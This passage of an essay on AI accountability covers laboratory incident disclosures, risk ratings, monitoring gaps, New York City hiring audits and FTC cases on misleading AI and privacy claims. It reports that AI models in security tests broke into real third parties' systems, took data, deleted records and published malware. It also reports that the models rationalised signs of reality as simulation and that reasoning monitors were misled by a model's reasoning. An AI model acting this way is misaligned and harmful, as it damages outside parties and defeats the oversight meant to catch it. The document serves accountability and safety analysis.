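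All of this happened before OpenAI published the card. The people who wrote the card may not have known about it, since OpenAI says that even the leaders of the July response had not understood the significance of the messages. If the writers didn't know, an outside reviewer who asked only them would not have found out either.

OpenAI did not run its usual monitors of models' written reasoning on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but the company knew what to look for when it tested the system. The published assessment was too narrow, because it covered neither the main model nor the setting, and the follow-up was also faulty.

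### Claude in other organisations' systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, described three incidents in 141,006 runs. An outside partner had built the tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available.

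On 2 September Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not said whether it could confirm that these three incidents were the only ones. A week later the company disclosed a fourth, from January. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR, before METR's outside investigation began. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

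| Model | What it did | What it made of signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Attacked after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, took data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
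| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed | Reasoned that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" because, it said, Claude had believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

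Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that it had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and that it was willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. A company's first account of an incident deserves as much caution as its risk ratings, because the company has a stake in the findings and often has not finished investigating.

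Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards, but its testing before release did not show that they could be this severe. Anthropic had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits.

METR's suspicion in March that Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 might have missed serious misbehaviour now looks well founded. An early version of that model had already broken into outside systems in January, though neither METR nor Anthropic knew it. (METR's main worry was about hidden goals, and Anthropic found no sign of those in any of the four cases.)

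Inadequate checks were mostly to blame. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's security drive that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Afterwards, the company mostly ran only automated reviews of a sample of the transcripts. Mowshowitz sees this as a problem for the August risk report, which relied partly on the claim that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved.

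Better monitors may not be enough. When Anthropic ran its new monitors of written reasoning on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them, too, to classify the environment as simulated, but its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic also says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the three main incidents. Casar objected to an earlier version of that claim because nobody outside the company could test it without the logs. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR wide access to the rest.

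These tests created some danger themselves, although they were meant to reveal it. Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar problem, and told OpenAI on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had gone beyond the limits of one of its routine evaluations. Anthropic now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify that the test environment is sealed, state what is off limits and monitor each run as it happens. An evaluator's report would be more useful if it covered these precautions along with the scores.

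### Ratings and admissions

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so they do not prove that any rating was wrong. But they led Anthropic to raise two ratings, the February one for chemical and biological weapons and the one for alignment. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it raised its alignment rating from "very low" to "low" because it was less certain after the incidents in security tests. In its August report, Anthropic had said that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and Claude, in its review of that report, described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company".

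Readers need to know what a rating was before they can check it against later events, and the ratings are hard to follow. Anthropic called alignment risk "low" in its card for Mythos 5, and wrote that this "remains" its assessment. In the later card for Claude Opus 5, it rated the risk from that model and from Fable 5 as "very low". The company may have meant to distinguish between the models, or it may have used the words loosely.

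The companies' admissions have held up better. In its risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they posed significant risks for that model but warned that such rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". Mythos 5 was more capable, and Anthropic's monitoring missed what that model did. OpenAI also identified the right weakness when it noted that GPT-5.6 exceeded the user's intent, though it played down the size of the problem. A regulator would have learned more by asking each company what it had done about the faults it admitted than by watching for changes in the ratings.

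### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City required audits of some AI products before any state required them of frontier developers. Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to use certain software to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the software selects and divides it by the highest share for any group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and still comply, although other laws against discrimination apply.

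Few employers published anything at first. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to job candidates from 13.

These counts do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only software that replaces a human decision or substantially assists it, and employers judge for themselves whether their software does. An employer without a published audit might use no such software, might have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or might be ignoring the law. A job applicant could not tell which from the employer's website.

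The city was also poorly placed to tell them apart. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law over its first two years. The department received only two complaints in that time. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors also made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and three quarters of them never reached the department.

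Waiting for complaints was unlikely to work, because applicants seldom know that software rejected them. The law's scope made it hard to know who owed an audit, and because the city's follow-up was weak, few employers had to explain themselves. When Illinois's audits begin in 2028, the state should find it easier to identify who owes one, since there are only a handful of large frontier developers, but it will still need someone to read what they file.

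### Claims a regulator could test

The clearest case of a false claim about an AI product involves a relatively simple tool. Workado, an American company, advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general text.

The FTC also alleged that Workado claimed to have developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts, when the underlying model worked effectively only on academic writing. Workado settled, and the FTC's order bars it from making claims about accuracy without competent and reliable evidence.

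Workado's claim was itself at fault. The FTC could act because Workado had published a number that others could check by running the product on texts of known origin. If Workado had advertised "a very low risk of error", the case would have been much harder to bring. This gives companies an incentive to be vague, unless buyers insist on figures.

The FTC's 2026 inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI may show how broadly the same law applies. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC has not publicly established that either company deceived anyone.

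Internal records can show whether a factual statement about safeguards was true, such as a statement about who vets the people exempt from a filter. This makes such statements more like Workado's claim of 98% accuracy than like a risk rating of "very low". The FTC can demand those records, but most readers of a risk report cannot.

### Seals without checks

A certificate can be misleading even when the certifier's standards are good, if the certifier does not carry out the checks. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it recertified every company each year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this annual review in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe said that the lapses affected fewer than one in ten of the reviews due in that period. It agreed to pay $200,000 to settle, which is less than $200 for each missed review.

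Visitors to those websites could not tell, because the seal looked the same whether or not TRUSTe had checked the site that year. TRUSTe went on missing checks for six years because its customers had little reason to complain about them. A buyer relying on a certificate for an AI agent faces the same risk.

Delve is a startup that automates the paperwork for SOC 2 reports and similar audits. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused it of supplying customers with fabricated evidence and relying on audit firms that approved reports with little scrutiny. Delve denied this, saying that it provides templates rather than fake evidence, that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor.

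To settle the matter, someone would need to check the auditors' own files for which records they examined and when, and ask the customer's staff whether they remember being asked for those records. The anonymous accusation is not enough, and neither is Delve's reply, because an auditor can be licensed and independent on paper and still do very little work.
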